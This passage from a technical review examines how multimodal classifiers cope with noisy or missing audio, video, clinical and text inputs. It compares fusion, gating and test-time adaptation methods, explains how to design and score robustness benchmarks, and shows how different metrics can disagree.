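Palo and colleagues then added three levels of noise not used in training. The table gives the average weight, the average effective precision (r/σ²) and the AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart. The weights come from a single training run, while the AUROC figures are averages over five runs.

| Stream | Noise | Weight | Effective precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
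| Heart trace | None | 0.447 | 0.123 | 0.758 |
| Heart trace | Moderate | 0.357 | 0.108 | 0.755 |
| Heart trace | Severe | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.745 |
| Laboratory values | None | 0.366 | 0.140 | 0.758 |
| Laboratory values | Severe | 0.107 | 0.027 | 0.769 |
| X-ray | None | 0.554 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| X-ray | Severe | 0.570 | 0.590 | 0.757 |

The weight given to the heart trace fell under moderate noise, as it should, but under severe noise it rose above its level for a clean trace. The trace's effective precision nearly doubled, so it had the most influence when it was least reliable. Removing the noisy trace still made the classifier worse, lowering its AUROC to 0.728.

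The weight given to the laboratory values responded correctly, but this brought no benefit because the model evidently gained nothing from those values even when they were clean. AUROC rose by a point at the severe setting, where random numbers replaced all the values, and it also rose, to 0.766, when the laboratory stream was missing.

In a comparison with simpler versions of the method, the reliability weights did not appear to protect against noise in the heart trace. Severe noise lowered the score by 0.9 points without the weights, by 3.0 points with them, and by 1.4 points for the full method, which adds training on missing streams. Scores on clean data varied by one to two points between runs, so this order could be due to chance.

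On validation data for the mortality task, training on missing streams raised average AUROC with incomplete inputs from 0.786 to 0.812. The weights also seemed to help with missing streams. Adding them to an otherwise identical version of the full method raised the same average from 0.810 to 0.825, but on the enlarged-heart task the gain was only 0.1 points.

### Teaching a model what poor quality looks like

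Mai, Han and Hu (2026), in *Addressing Missing and Noisy Modalities in One Solution*, train the quality estimator directly instead of relying on the prediction error to train it. The estimator learns to give pure Gaussian noise a score of 0 and features from which a single-input predictor makes almost no error a score of at least 0.95. Features between these extremes have no reliable labels, so they train it with rankings, which specify only that one set of features should score higher than another.

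This addresses the problem that Palo and colleagues encountered, but both the high and low labels are imperfect. A clear recording of an ambiguous remark won't get a high label, because the predictor gets it wrong. At the low end, hiss in a soundtrack rarely turns an encoder's features into pure random noise, and may instead make them resemble those of a different, clean sound.

Zhu and colleagues train their sentiment classifier with noisy and missing streams. The classifier predicts a variance for each feature of a stream and sets the stream's weight to 1 / (1 + average variance). An average variance of 1 gives a weight of 0.5, and an average of 9 gives 0.1. The remaining weight goes to a fixed vector learned in training, which gradually replaces the stream as its predicted variance rises.

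The training loss for an example is

½e^(−s)(y − ŷ)² + ½s

where y is the true sentiment score, ŷ the prediction and s the logarithm of the predicted variance of the error. For a given error, the loss is lowest when e^s equals the squared error, so the model learns to predict large variances where it makes large errors. But s describes the fused prediction. The loss doesn't specify which stream caused the error, and the model has to work that out from many examples.

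On MOSI, a dataset of opinion videos, raising the noise setting λ from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered this classifier's accuracy from 89.4% to 87.7%. The accuracy of SAM-LML, the best competing method, fell slightly less, from 88.4% to 87.3%, but was lower at both settings.

Zhu and colleagues attribute their model's robustness more to its design than to training on damaged data. As evidence, they report that it reached 53.6% accuracy on a seven-class test with mixed damage after training only on clean data, while SAM-LML reached 52.5% after training on damaged data. However, their model also scored 53.6% on the clean test, and all four damaged-test scores for MMA, another model trained on clean data, match its clean-test scores exactly. Clean-test results may have been entered in the damaged-test table by mistake, so this comparison can't show how much of the robustness comes from the design.

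### Gates based on feature strength

A gate multiplies a stream's features by the stream's estimated quality. Energy-based gating estimates quality from the model's own outputs. Kim and Riggan tested a version that uses only the length of the feature vector and has no learned parameters. They compared it with dropout and with a learned gate combined with adaptive dropout, which drops a stream more often when its estimated quality is low. The table gives the agreement score for two video encoders, with both streams and with the sound set to zero.

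| Method | VideoMAE, both | VideoMAE, no sound | I3D, both | I3D, no sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.242 | 0.069 |
| Energy-based gate | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.241 | 0.068 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.382 | 0.334 | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| Adaptive dropout | 0.397 | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.159 |
| Learned gate and adaptive dropout | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.286 | 0.188 |

The energy-based gate made no difference when the sound was missing, which makes sense because zero times any weight is still zero. The gate can rescale the remaining stream, but it can't train the later layers to work without the missing one, as dropout does. Most of the learned gate's apparent benefit also came from the dropout used with it. These tests used missing streams, so they don't show whether a gate would help with a noisy one, whose weight it could reduce.

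### Adapting the model at test time

Test-time adaptation has no labels from which to compute the usual error, so most methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions instead:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each class. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits and a 90/10 prediction has 0.47. Minimising entropy therefore makes the model more confident in whichever class is already ahead. This helps if the leading class is usually right. If it's usually wrong, the updates reinforce the mistakes, and a model that gives every clip the same label with full confidence has an entropy of zero.

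TENT, an early method for adapting a model at test time, updates only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, which keep features in a standard range. READ, a method designed for sound and video, leaves those parameters fixed. When applied to the CAV-MAE model, it updates the attention weights in the layer that first combines sound and video tokens, so it can change how much the model relies on each input.

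READ's loss also contains two safeguards. The first term is −p log p for each clip, where p is the probability of the leading class. It peaks at p = 1/e (about 0.37), so minimising it makes predictions above that level more confident and those below it less confident, which avoids reinforcing weak guesses. The second term rewards varied predictions across the batch, which discourages the model from giving every clip the same label.

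Maharana and colleagues tested these methods on their most severely corrupted inputs, and added two that give uncertain predictions less weight. EATA updates the normalisation layers, while AV2C, which they developed, updates the same attention weights as READ. The table shows CAV-MAE's accuracy.

| Method | VGGSound-2C, both damaged | VGGSound-2C, sound damaged | VGGSound-2C, picture damaged | Kinetics-2C, both damaged |
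|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 35.5% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| TENT | 19.1% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| EATA | 43.0% | – | – | 61.2% |
| READ | 38.7% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| AV2C | 44.1% | 54.8% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

On VGGSound-2C, AV2C recovered 8.5 of the 30 points that CAV-MAE had lost when both sound and picture were damaged, and 4.3 of the 15 lost when only the sound was damaged. When only the picture was damaged, all three adaptation methods did slightly worse than no adaptation. On Kinetics-2C, READ gained 1.3 points when only the sound was damaged and 1.6 when only the picture was.

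EATA beat TENT by 24 points on VGGSound-2C, although both methods update normalisation layers, and AV2C beat EATA by only about a point. Giving less weight to uncertain predictions therefore seems to matter more than which layers change. This casts some doubt on Maharana and colleagues' argument that updating normalisation layers leads to overfitting.

The gain depended on the kind of damage. With Gaussian noise in both streams of VGGSound-2C, AV2C raised accuracy from 20.4% to 38.3%. With compression, AV2C raised it only from 17.3% to 21.2%, and READ lowered it to 12.9%. With "interference", which silences parts of the sound, no method raised accuracy by more than a percentage point. Adaptation can't restore missing sound, although it can help a model process unfamiliar features.

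Maharana and colleagues attribute READ's weaknesses to a growing imbalance in attention. With Gaussian noise in both streams, the average attention from sound tokens to picture tokens rose by about half over 100 updates. They argue that this bias builds up and harms performance on later batches. But READ raised accuracy by 18 points with the same noise, so the imbalance alone can't explain why it failed with compression.

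### Adaptation when the damage keeps changing

Those tests covered one kind of damage at a time. In *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting*, Maharana, Mehra and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of damage to the picture, or six to the sound, one after another without resetting the model, and left the other stream intact. Their method, AVReCAP, appears here with the smallest memory they list for each dataset.

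| Dataset and damaged stream | No adaptation | TENT | READ | AVReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics50, picture | 59.7% | 11.3% | 49.5% | 62.8% |
| Kinetics50, sound | 69.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 70.9% |
| VGGSound, picture | 55.9% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 56.2% |
| VGGSound, sound | 25.0% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

TENT and READ did worse than the unadapted model in three of the four tests. The largest losses came when the damage affected the more informative stream, which is the picture in Kinetics50 and the sound in VGGSound. Many predictions are then wrong, and each update builds on earlier mistakes. In the Kinetics50 picture test, READ was 3.4 points ahead of the unadapted model on the first kind of damage, Gaussian noise. By the last, JPEG compression, its accuracy had fallen to 27.3%, compared with 62.0% for the unadapted model.

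AVReCAP stores copies of the attention weights, each with the average and spread of the pixel values and sound frequencies in the batches it came from. For each new batch, it finds the stored copy with the most similar statistics. If that copy is close enough, the method loads its weights and continues from there. Otherwise, it continues from the current weights and stores the result as a new copy. When the memory is full, it merges the two most similar copies.

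The method relies on adaptation to one kind of damage carrying over to others. Maharana, Mehra and colleagues tested this by adapting the attention weights to Gaussian noise in the picture and then freezing them. With the frozen weights, the model also outperformed the original on shot and impulse noise, and slightly on blur, though weights adapted to blur worked better there.

Adapting to damaged inputs can also make a classifier perform worse on clean ones than if it had not adapted. After a sequence of 15 kinds of damage to both streams of VGGSound, READ's performance on clean clips had dropped by 27.9%, compared with 2.9% for AVReCAP.

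### Elaborate methods against a simple baseline

Most of these results come from papers that propose the winning method. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) instead reimplemented 19 published methods and compared them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 streams. Its baseline has one encoder per stream, followed by a transformer that masks missing streams. All the methods used the same encoders, and each was tuned under a controlled budget.

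None of the 19 methods, including those designed for missing streams, reliably beat the baseline. The best method had only about a 30% probability of beating it by more than one point. For three methods, the probability that the baseline was better exceeded 95%. One was DGL, the balancing method that had done very well on the acted emotions of CREMA-D.

Rheude and colleagues also surveyed how papers on such methods test their claims. None of the papers reported hyperparameter tuning or a test of statistical significance, and only 21% gave error bars. Some published gains may therefore come from better tuning or chance. Their own study covers complete and missing streams but not noisy or compressed ones, where a more elaborate method might still have an advantage.

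Differences in training can also make the same type of model look strong in one study and weak in another. On Palo and colleagues' mortality task, the mixture-of-experts model Flex-MoE had the highest AUROC when one stream was noisy, at 0.859 compared with 0.856 for their own method. In MuteBench, mixture-of-experts models as a group lost the most performance when whole streams were missing.

The two studies tested different kinds of damage and trained their models differently. FuseMoE, another mixture-of-experts model, had done well with gaps in MuteBench. Palo and colleagues trained Flex-MoE on incomplete inputs but the simple fusion models only on complete ones. MuteBench trained every model with the same kind and rate of loss as in the test, so no model alone had the advantage of training on incomplete inputs.

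Flex-MoE's lead under noise didn't extend to the enlarged-heart task either, where severe noise in the heart trace lowered its AUROC by 4.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for simple early fusion.

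## Designing a robustness test

Disagreements like the one over Flex-MoE are hard to settle because the studies used different types of damage, severities and training data. Benchmarks remove some of these differences by setting these conditions in advance.

### What standard benchmarks fixed

In *MULTIBENCH* (2021), Liang and colleagues ran 20 fusion methods with the same data splits and training loop, so that only the method varied. Some of their robustness tests damaged each stream separately, for example by cropping images or misspelling words. Others damaged several streams together, for example by removing a stretch of time from a recording. The researchers then plotted performance against the amount of damage.

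Liang and colleagues also accepted only tasks in which a model can in principle predict the label from a single stream. This excludes tasks that involve answering questions about a picture, and it suits tests that damage one stream, because the intact stream still contains evidence about the label.

Two tests that use the same dataset may not damage its inputs in the same way. AV-MNIST makes its digits harder to recognise by removing 75% of the energy in the images and adding everyday noises to the speech, but the code for this was never released. Public scripts differ on whether to keep at most or at least 25% of the image energy, and Liang and colleagues warn against comparing scores between versions. Testers should therefore publish their code and, where licences allow, the damaged files.

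Later benchmarks each extended a different part of this protocol. Maharana and colleagues added five severity levels and damage that affects sound and picture together, Zheng and colleagues distinguished gaps in a stream from loss of the whole stream, and Kang and colleagues had people check the damaged inputs. *MULTIBENCH++* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection to 37 datasets, tuned the methods automatically and ran each one three times, but its main results don't include tests with added damage. The original *MULTIBENCH* does include missing stretches of time and damage curves, so Zheng and colleagues are too harsh in listing it as having neither gaps nor severity levels.

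### Starting from a deployment question

Suppose a video platform wants to classify clips filmed with phones, using a classifier like CAV-MAE, which assigns ten-second clips to one of 309 classes. The platform wants to know how much accuracy the classifier loses when the audio or video stream is bad and the other is intact, and whether to switch the bad stream off.

The tester chooses which kinds of damage to test by looking through a few hundred real uploads and noting their faults. Common faults in the sound might be traffic noise, low bitrates and short dropouts. In the picture, they might be grain in dark scenes, heavy H.264 compression and stretches of black frames.

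A test meant to expose weaknesses can focus on the kinds of damage that reduce performance most. For SCEVAL, Kang and colleagues left out light JPEG compression and mild reverberation because a competent model can perform well despite them. They built their joint conditions from the six kinds of damage that caused the largest losses. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the average loss across these conditions doesn't estimate the average loss in everyday use.

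### Adding the damage before preprocessing

The tester decodes the original clip, damages one stream and passes the result to the classifier as if it were an ordinary upload. The tester therefore adds traffic noise to the waveform before the software computes the spectrogram, and applies H.264 compression before the software extracts and crops the frames.

The strength of a corruption can depend on whether it is applied before or after preprocessing. Suppose the software shrinks a frame from 720 pixels high to 224 by averaging neighboring pixels. Each new pixel averages about ten old ones, which divides the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by about 3.2. Noise added after the shrinking would be more than three times as strong at the same nominal setting.

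MuteBench adds gaps to data after preprocessing, and some of its inputs are vectors that other encoders computed beforehand. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore tests the fusion layer and not the image and text encoders.

The classifier should also get its full normal input. Maharana and colleagues gave CAV-MAE a single frame from each clip, which is enough to test noise. But testing a partial gap in the video takes more than one frame, because a single frame would be either intact or missing. The platform's test therefore uses all ten frames.

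### Why equal severity numbers can mean unequal damage

"Severity 3" means the third setting on a list, which might contain signal-to-noise ratios for noise and bitrates for compression. Unless someone has matched the settings, severity 3 of noise and severity 3 of compression are not comparable. The steps between levels can also be uneven. Maharana and colleagues found that the performance of TBN, one of their two models for kitchen videos, dropped sharply beyond severity 3 of compression.

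SCEVAL uses one severity scale for 14 kinds of damage. These are four of them at severity 70, with the share of damaged copies that human checkers rejected as uninterpretable and the average loss of the 14 models on the rest:

| Damage at severity 70 | Setting | Copies rejected | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual noise | Standard deviation of 90 | 2.4% | 11.4 |
| Low resolution | Scaled to 30% | 1.4% | 0.8 |
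| Occlusion | 70% of the picture covered | 82.7% | 3.0 |
| Muted sound | 70% of the sound silenced | 55.6% | 7.5 |

The same number describes a change that barely affected anyone and one that made most pictures unreadable. Verbal labels have the same problem. In Palo and colleagues' enlarged-heart test, "severe" damage to the laboratory values meant replacing every value with a random number, while "severe" damage to the heart trace meant adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.30 to a signal between −1 and 1.

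A test can remove more or less of a stream than intended. MuteBench removes data in whole blocks, each 5 to 10% of the recording, and rounds the number of blocks. If all block lengths are equally likely, a test set to remove 20% removes about 17% of a recording with 48 time steps but 23% of one with 250. The tester should log how much each copy actually lost.

### Three ways to set severity

Physical units, such as decibels or kilobits per second, make a test repeatable, and engineers can compare them with measurements from real devices. But they don't provide a common scale for different kinds of damage. Expressing compression error as a signal-to-noise ratio doesn't solve this, because errors of equal power can have very different effects, as the earlier coefficient example showed.

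A tester could put noise and compression on a common scale by finding the noise level and the bitrate at which people still recognise 90% of the clips. But codecs are designed to make their errors hard for people to notice, and those errors can still affect an encoder. Maharana and colleagues report that models struggled with compressed clips whose picture and sound were still clear to people. Compression matched to noise in this way would probably be much harsher for the classifier than the noise. Human panels are also slow and expensive.

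The tester can instead choose settings that lower a single-input classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a sound-only classifier gets 60% of validation clips right with clean sound, 53% at 20 dB and 45% at 10 dB. To find the noise level that lowers its accuracy by 10 points, the tester interpolates between the last two scores. The target of 50% is three eighths of the way from 53% to 45%, which gives about 16 dB. The tester finds the bitrate that causes a 10-point loss in the same way. If the fused classifier then loses 4 points with the noise and 7 with the compression, it compensates better for the noise.

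This scale depends on the classifier and the data. A classifier trained with noise would need much more noise to lose 10 points. Which kind of damage hurts more can also change between datasets. When Maharana and colleagues damaged both streams, CAV-MAE did worse with rain than with smoke on VGGSound-2C (29.9% against 32.9%), but better on Kinetics-2C (58.5% against 48.2%). Equal losses can also come from different errors, since one kind of damage may make the scores vague and another may make them confidently wrong.

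For the platform's question, the most useful scale for the severity of a corruption is how much it lowers the score of a classifier that uses only the corrupted input, because this separates the damage to that input from the effect of fusion. The tester trains one reference classifier on sound and one on the picture, both with clean clips, and finds the settings that lower their scores by 5, 10 and 20 points on validation clips. The published results still give every setting in physical units, so that others can repeat the test without the reference classifiers.

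### Baselines

A robustness test needs to score the classifier on the same clips with both streams clean, with one stream damaged, and with that stream missing. Comparing the last two scores shows whether the classifier would do better without the damaged stream. The test also needs classifiers trained on sound alone and on the picture alone, each run on the clean and damaged versions of its own stream.

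The fused classifier may not beat the single-input classifiers. On a small set of action videos in *MULTIBENCH*, Liang and colleagues found that the best single-input classifier got 56.5% right. The best fusion method that earlier work had proposed for the dataset got 56.1%, and the best of the other fusion methods got 23.7%.

The baseline for a classifier's accuracy is what it could achieve by guessing. With 309 classes, a uniform random guess is right 0.3% of the time. When classes are uneven in size, always predicting the most common one can be far more accurate. In the test data of Palo and colleagues, 1,444 of 1,918 patients had an enlarged heart, so a classifier that always predicted one would be 75.3% accurate. On their mortality task, always predicting survival would be 97.2% accurate. Palo and colleagues report AUROC, on which a constant prediction scores only 0.5.

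A model can also beat chance without using the damaged evidence. When Kang and colleagues gave their models only the question and the four answer options, the models scored between 28.0% and 38.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The tester can run a similar check on the clip classifier by leaving out both streams.

### Whether the label is still recoverable

Heavy damage can remove the evidence for the correct answer, and a wrong prediction is then weak evidence about the classifier. Kang and colleagues had at least two people judge each of 19,944 damaged pictures and soundtracks. The judges agreed on 88.7%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The researchers kept 80.5% overall, but the share fell as severity rose, from 95.6% at severity 10 to 87.1% at 30, 75.3% at 50 and 63.9% at 70.

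Removing damaged copies that checkers cannot interpret biases the test towards easier examples. Suppose half the clips are easy, and the classifier gets 90% of them right when they are clean and 80% when they are damaged. On the hard half, it gets 60% and 30%. Damage then lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 55%, a loss of 20 points. If checkers reject four fifths of the hard damaged clips and none of the easy ones, accuracy on the remaining damaged clips is 71.7%. Compared with clean accuracy on all clips, the loss seems to be only 3.3 points.

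Comparing clean and damaged versions of the same remaining clips gives a loss of 13.3 points, which is a fair figure for those clips but not for the full set. Kang and colleagues specify this matched comparison for their formal tests, but they calculate the losses in their main results by subtracting each score from clean accuracy on all 273 questions. For the four kinds of damage with the most rejections, they treat the measured loss as a lower limit.

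A damaged copy can be interpretable but lack the information needed to support the original answer. For example, a partly muted clip may contain clear speech but be missing the one sentence that matters. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second check on a sample of copies. People answered from the damaged input without knowing the original answer, then judged whether the original answer was still defensible. Nobody saw two versions of the same question. The last two columns cover only copies whose original answer still held.

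| Input | People's accuracy | Original answer still held | Models' loss, in points | People's loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.7% | 99.3% | – | – |
| Worst damage to text | 90.5% | 94.7% | 10.7 | 1.8 |
| Worst damage to picture | 87.3% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Worst damage to sound | 89.6% | 95.1% | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Worst damage to text and picture | 80.4% | 88.5% | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Worst damage to all three | 76.2% | 84.8% | 15.5 | 4.6 |

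Checking whether the answer still holds after the damage greatly changes the comparison between people and models. Across all the sampled copies with a damaged picture, people lost 9.4 points from their clean accuracy, which looks close to the models' loss of 11.0. On the copies whose answer still held, people lost only 2.2 points, a fifth of the models' loss.

The procedure may explain part of that gap. Someone who has just given a different answer may be more likely to call the original one indefensible, which would remove people's own mistakes from the comparison. Having another person judge the original answer would be safer.

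For the platform's test, 200 clips are enough for a useful check. People judge nine versions of each clip: the clean one, the two with re-recorded soundtracks described below, and the harshest setting of each of the six kinds of damage. They always get both streams, as the classifier does. If two people judge each version and nobody sees a clip twice, the check takes 18 people and 3,600 judgments. People can't choose among 309 classes, so they choose from the correct class and 19 similar ones, and the tester limits the classifier to the same 20 for this comparison. All clips stay in the main results, and the tester uses the sample to estimate how much of the loss a better classifier could have avoided.

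### Seen, unseen and recorded damage

Palo and colleagues measured how well a model handles unfamiliar damage by testing on kinds that were absent from training. MuteBench uses the same kinds of damage in training and testing, so its results show how well a model can perform when it has been trained for them.

Suppose the platform's classifier trained with traffic noise between 5 and 20 dB. The test then uses different traffic recordings, and the results are labeled as covering a type of damage seen in training, with any settings outside the trained range marked. The sound-only baseline must train with the same noise. Otherwise, it could do worse because of its training rather than because it lacks a picture. Compression is a borderline case between seen and unseen damage because the training clips were already mildly compressed.

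Simulated damage omits some effects found in real inputs. For example, adding traffic noise to a soundtrack doesn't reproduce a phone's noise suppression, and such processing may have caused many of the errors in the video-call tests. Real low-quality uploads include these effects but have no clean version for comparison.

Re-recording the soundtracks avoids this problem. The tester plays each one through a loudspeaker beside a road, records it with a phone, lines the recording up with the original video and runs the classifier again. VGGSound-2C has 14,046 clips, so this takes about 39 hours. The loudspeaker also changes the sound, so the tester makes a second recording in a quiet room to measure how much of the drop in performance comes from the equipment rather than the traffic.

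### Random draws, training runs and sample size

With paired draws, every model gets the same damaged copies. If each model had its own random noise, a car horn might cover the only bark in a clip for one model and a silent moment for another, so part of the difference between their scores would be due to chance.

MuteBench computes each mask from a seed and the clip's identity, so Zheng and colleagues can reproduce the mask for any model. In Palo and colleagues' mortality task, the random draw depends on the experiment's seed, the damaged stream and the severity, but not on the model. The platform's test also leaves severity out of the seed, so each clip gets the same traffic recording at every noise level, and its longer gaps contain the shorter ones. As a result, only the severity changes from one point on the curve to the next.

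Different clips should get different noise, as in AVROBUSTBENCH. If every clip got the same noise recording, a lucky choice would affect the whole test set, and adding clips wouldn't average it out. In SCEVAL, Kang and colleagues found that the worst of three draws was 1.4 to 2.6 points below the average under the most damaging conditions for four models, on at most 273 questions. If each clip is damaged independently, these chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of clips. With 14,046 clips they should be about a seventh as large, so three draws are enough for the platform's test.

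Chance affects training as well as the test damage. Palo and colleagues trained each model five times, but each new seed also changed the damage, so the spread of their scores combines variation from both. The platform's tester trains each classifier five times and tests all five versions on the same three random draws of damage, so the two sources of variation can be separated.

The repetitions don't enlarge the sample. Three draws and five training runs produce 210,690 predictions for each noise level, but these come from 14,046 clips, or about 45 per class. Clips from the same video are also not fully independent. Liang and colleagues report that the 686 segments in MOSI's test set come from only 31 videos. A tester should therefore state the number of source videos as well as clips, since both affect how precise the scores are.

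### The conditions and the number of runs

The platform's question is about one bad stream at a time, so the table has no conditions that damage both. Combining the nine simulated sound settings with the nine picture settings would add 81 conditions. If a weak connection often damages both streams, the tester can add the few most common combinations.

In the table, a pass is one trained classifier's predictions for all 14,046 clips. Noise and gaps each have three settings, with three random draws per setting. Compression is deterministic, so each of its three settings needs only one pass.

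| Condition | Kind seen in training | Passes, sound and picture | Passes, sound only | Passes, picture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both streams clean | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic noise in the sound | Yes | 9 | 9 | – |
| Low-bitrate sound | Only mildly | 3 | 3 | – |
| Gap in the sound | No | 9 | 9 | – |
| Sound re-recorded in a quiet room | No | 1 | 1 | – |
| Sound re-recorded beside a road | Only the noise | 1 | 1 | – |
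| Grain in the picture | No | 9 | – | 9 |
| H.264 compression of the picture | Only mildly | 3 | – | 3 |
| Gap in the picture | No | 9 | – | 9 |
| Sound missing | No | 1 | – | – |
| Picture missing | No | 1 | – | – |
| Chance and most common class | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for one training run | – | 47 | 24 | 22 |

Testing the three classifiers from one training run takes 93 passes. Five training runs produce 15 classifiers, which take 465 passes to test, or about 6.5 million clip predictions. This count excludes calibration on validation clips and the check with both streams missing, which takes only one pass per trained fused classifier.

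## Reading the results of a robustness test

Each pass in the platform's test produces a score. The same two scores, one from clean data and one from damaged data, can make a classifier look robust or fragile depending on how the tester combines them.

### Absolute and relative robustness

Maharana and colleagues report two measures. If A is accuracy on clean clips and D is accuracy on damaged ones, both in percent, then

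absolute robustness = 1 − (A − D)/100

relative robustness = 1 − (A − D)/A = D/A

The first formula gives the loss in points out of 100, and the second gives it as a share of clean accuracy. These are some of their results with both streams damaged, but the formulas are the same when only one is damaged. Scores on AudioSet-2C are mean average precision (explained below) instead of accuracy.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Damaged | Absolute | Relative |
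|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE | VGGSound-2C | 65.5% | 35.5% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| AudioCLIP | VGGSound-2C | 26.8% | 11.1% | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| AudioCLIP | AudioSet-2C | 29.0% | 12.1% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Wav2CLIP | AudioSet-2C | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.55 |

On VGGSound-2C, AudioCLIP scores higher than CAV-MAE on absolute robustness but lower on relative robustness. AudioCLIP's clean score was only 26.8 points, so it couldn't lose 30 points as CAV-MAE did. Absolute robustness can never fall below one minus the clean score (as a fraction). For Wav2CLIP on AudioSet-2C, this minimum is 0.97, so its absolute robustness of 0.98 is almost meaningless.

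Relative robustness can also mislead. On AudioSet-2C, Wav2CLIP has higher relative robustness than AudioCLIP, although AudioCLIP scores about seven times as high on damaged clips. Someone choosing a classifier for damaged clips should look first at each model's score on those clips.

Neither measure takes account of guessing. If c is the accuracy of a guess, a corrected version is

(D − c)/(A − c)

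With 309 classes, c is about 0.3%, so the correction hardly matters. CAV-MAE stays at 0.54 and AudioCLIP at 0.41. On Kinetics-2C, with 32 classes, c is 3.1%, and AudioCLIP drops from 0.46 to 0.43. The correction has a large effect when there are two equally common classes. A classifier that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative robustness of 0.75, but its corrected ratio is 0.33 because it keeps only 10 of its 30 points above chance. The corrected ratio becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then very small.

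### Flat curves

In Palo and colleagues' enlarged-heart test, severe damage to the X-ray barely changed the AUROC of their model or of M³Care, a competing model that fills in missing streams from similar patients. The two models' results differed when the X-ray was removed.

| Model | Clean | X-ray severely damaged | X-ray removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo and colleagues' model | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.685 |
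| M³Care | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.610 |

The first model uses the X-ray, since its score drops 7 points without it. The other streams can't be making up for a ruined image, because they reach only 0.685 on their own. The damage therefore probably left the useful content intact. It consisted of some added noise and a blur spanning 13 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide, and an enlarged heart is big enough that its outline should survive that. Running an X-ray-only classifier on the same damaged images would test this explanation, because if it is right, that classifier's score should barely fall either.

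M³Care seems to ignore the X-ray, even though a classifier trained on X-rays alone reached 0.713. However, a score can also stay the same after a stream is removed because the other streams contain the same information. The tester can check for this by removing one of those as well. Without the laboratory values, M³Care scored 0.473 with the X-ray and 0.484 without it, so it made no use of the X-ray even when it had little other information. In the same comparison, removing the X-ray lowered the score of Palo and colleagues' model from 0.766 to 0.689.

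A tester can also estimate how much each input contributes to a decision. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for a model that classifies image-text pairs. As more of one input was removed, its estimated share of the decision fell steadily and the other input's share rose. A fully blanked input gets a share of zero by construction, so that endpoint is not evidence for the method. The gradual shift before it is more informative, and such a shift could reveal that a model is changing what it relies on while its accuracy stays flat.

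### Rising curves and misleading averages

Palo and colleagues' model did better with damaged laboratory values than with clean ones, and its AUROC rose with each step in severity (0.765, 0.768 and 0.769). Nine of the 11 fused models in the comparison did 0.4 to 1.0 points better with moderately damaged laboratory values than with clean ones. Eight of those nine also did better with the values removed.

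The clean values were apparently making predictions slightly worse, perhaps because the models had overfitted to them on only 4,232 training patients. Damage that reduces the influence of a harmful input can then improve performance. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all of them were tested on the same 1,918 patients. Performance can also rise with damage by chance, or because the testers discarded the hardest damaged copies. Robustness scores then exceed 1, although Maharana and colleagues describe both of their measures as lying between 0 and 1.

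Averaging scores across conditions can hide losses in one condition behind gains in another. Palo and colleagues' model averaged 0.759 over nine conditions (three streams at three severities), slightly above its score on clean data. Its score fell to 0.745 with severe noise in the heart trace, but it rose when the laboratory values were damaged, which offset the loss in the average.

An average can also favour the wrong model for a particular use. On Kinetics-2C, ImageBind averaged 26.8% over 15 kinds of damage and AudioCLIP averaged 23.6%. But AudioCLIP scored higher with compression (19.3% against 6.8%) and with rain (25.7% against 13.1%). A platform that receives mostly compressed clips would do better with AudioCLIP. The plain average is the right figure only if every kind of damage is equally common.

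Rankings can also change with severity, so a test at one severity may not show which model is best at another. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) added noise to one of two equally informative streams. An ensemble with members for both streams did best under mild noise, but one that used only the stronger stream was preferable under heavy noise.

Averages are still useful for catching mistakes. In Maharana and colleagues' table of results for each kind of damage, CAV-MAE and EquiAV have the same 15 scores on VGGSound-2C, with a mean of 33.8%. Their main results give CAV-MAE 35.5%, so the CAV-MAE row is probably a copy of EquiAV's. Another of their tables has 15 CAV-MAE scores that do average 35.5%.

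### Three metrics, one kind of damage

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. AUROC and average precision measure how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones, but they weight mistakes differently. To compute average precision, the tester goes down the ranking from the highest score, records the share of positives so far at each positive example, and averages these shares. Mean average precision is the average precision averaged over classes.

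Take an invented set of 1,000 clips, of which 10 contain a gunshot. On clean clips the classifier ranks all 10 at the top and flags only those. Noise then pushes 10 other clips above all of them, and the classifier flags these as well:

| Metric | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99% |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Half the alarms are now false. Accuracy and AUROC barely change, because 10 false alarms are few compared with 990 negative clips. Average precision drops sharply because the false alarms are at the top of the ranking.

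The same gap appears in real results when positives are rare. In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) used glucose sensor readings to predict whether a person with diabetes would have low blood sugar within an hour, which happened after 4.7% of readings. Their model's AUROC was 0.946, but its average precision was only 0.521.

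Which method scores higher can also depend on the metric. On Palo and colleagues' mortality task, where 2.7% of cases were positive, their method had a higher AUROC than Flex-MoE when streams were missing (0.798 against 0.783). But it had a smaller area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision (0.161 against 0.170).

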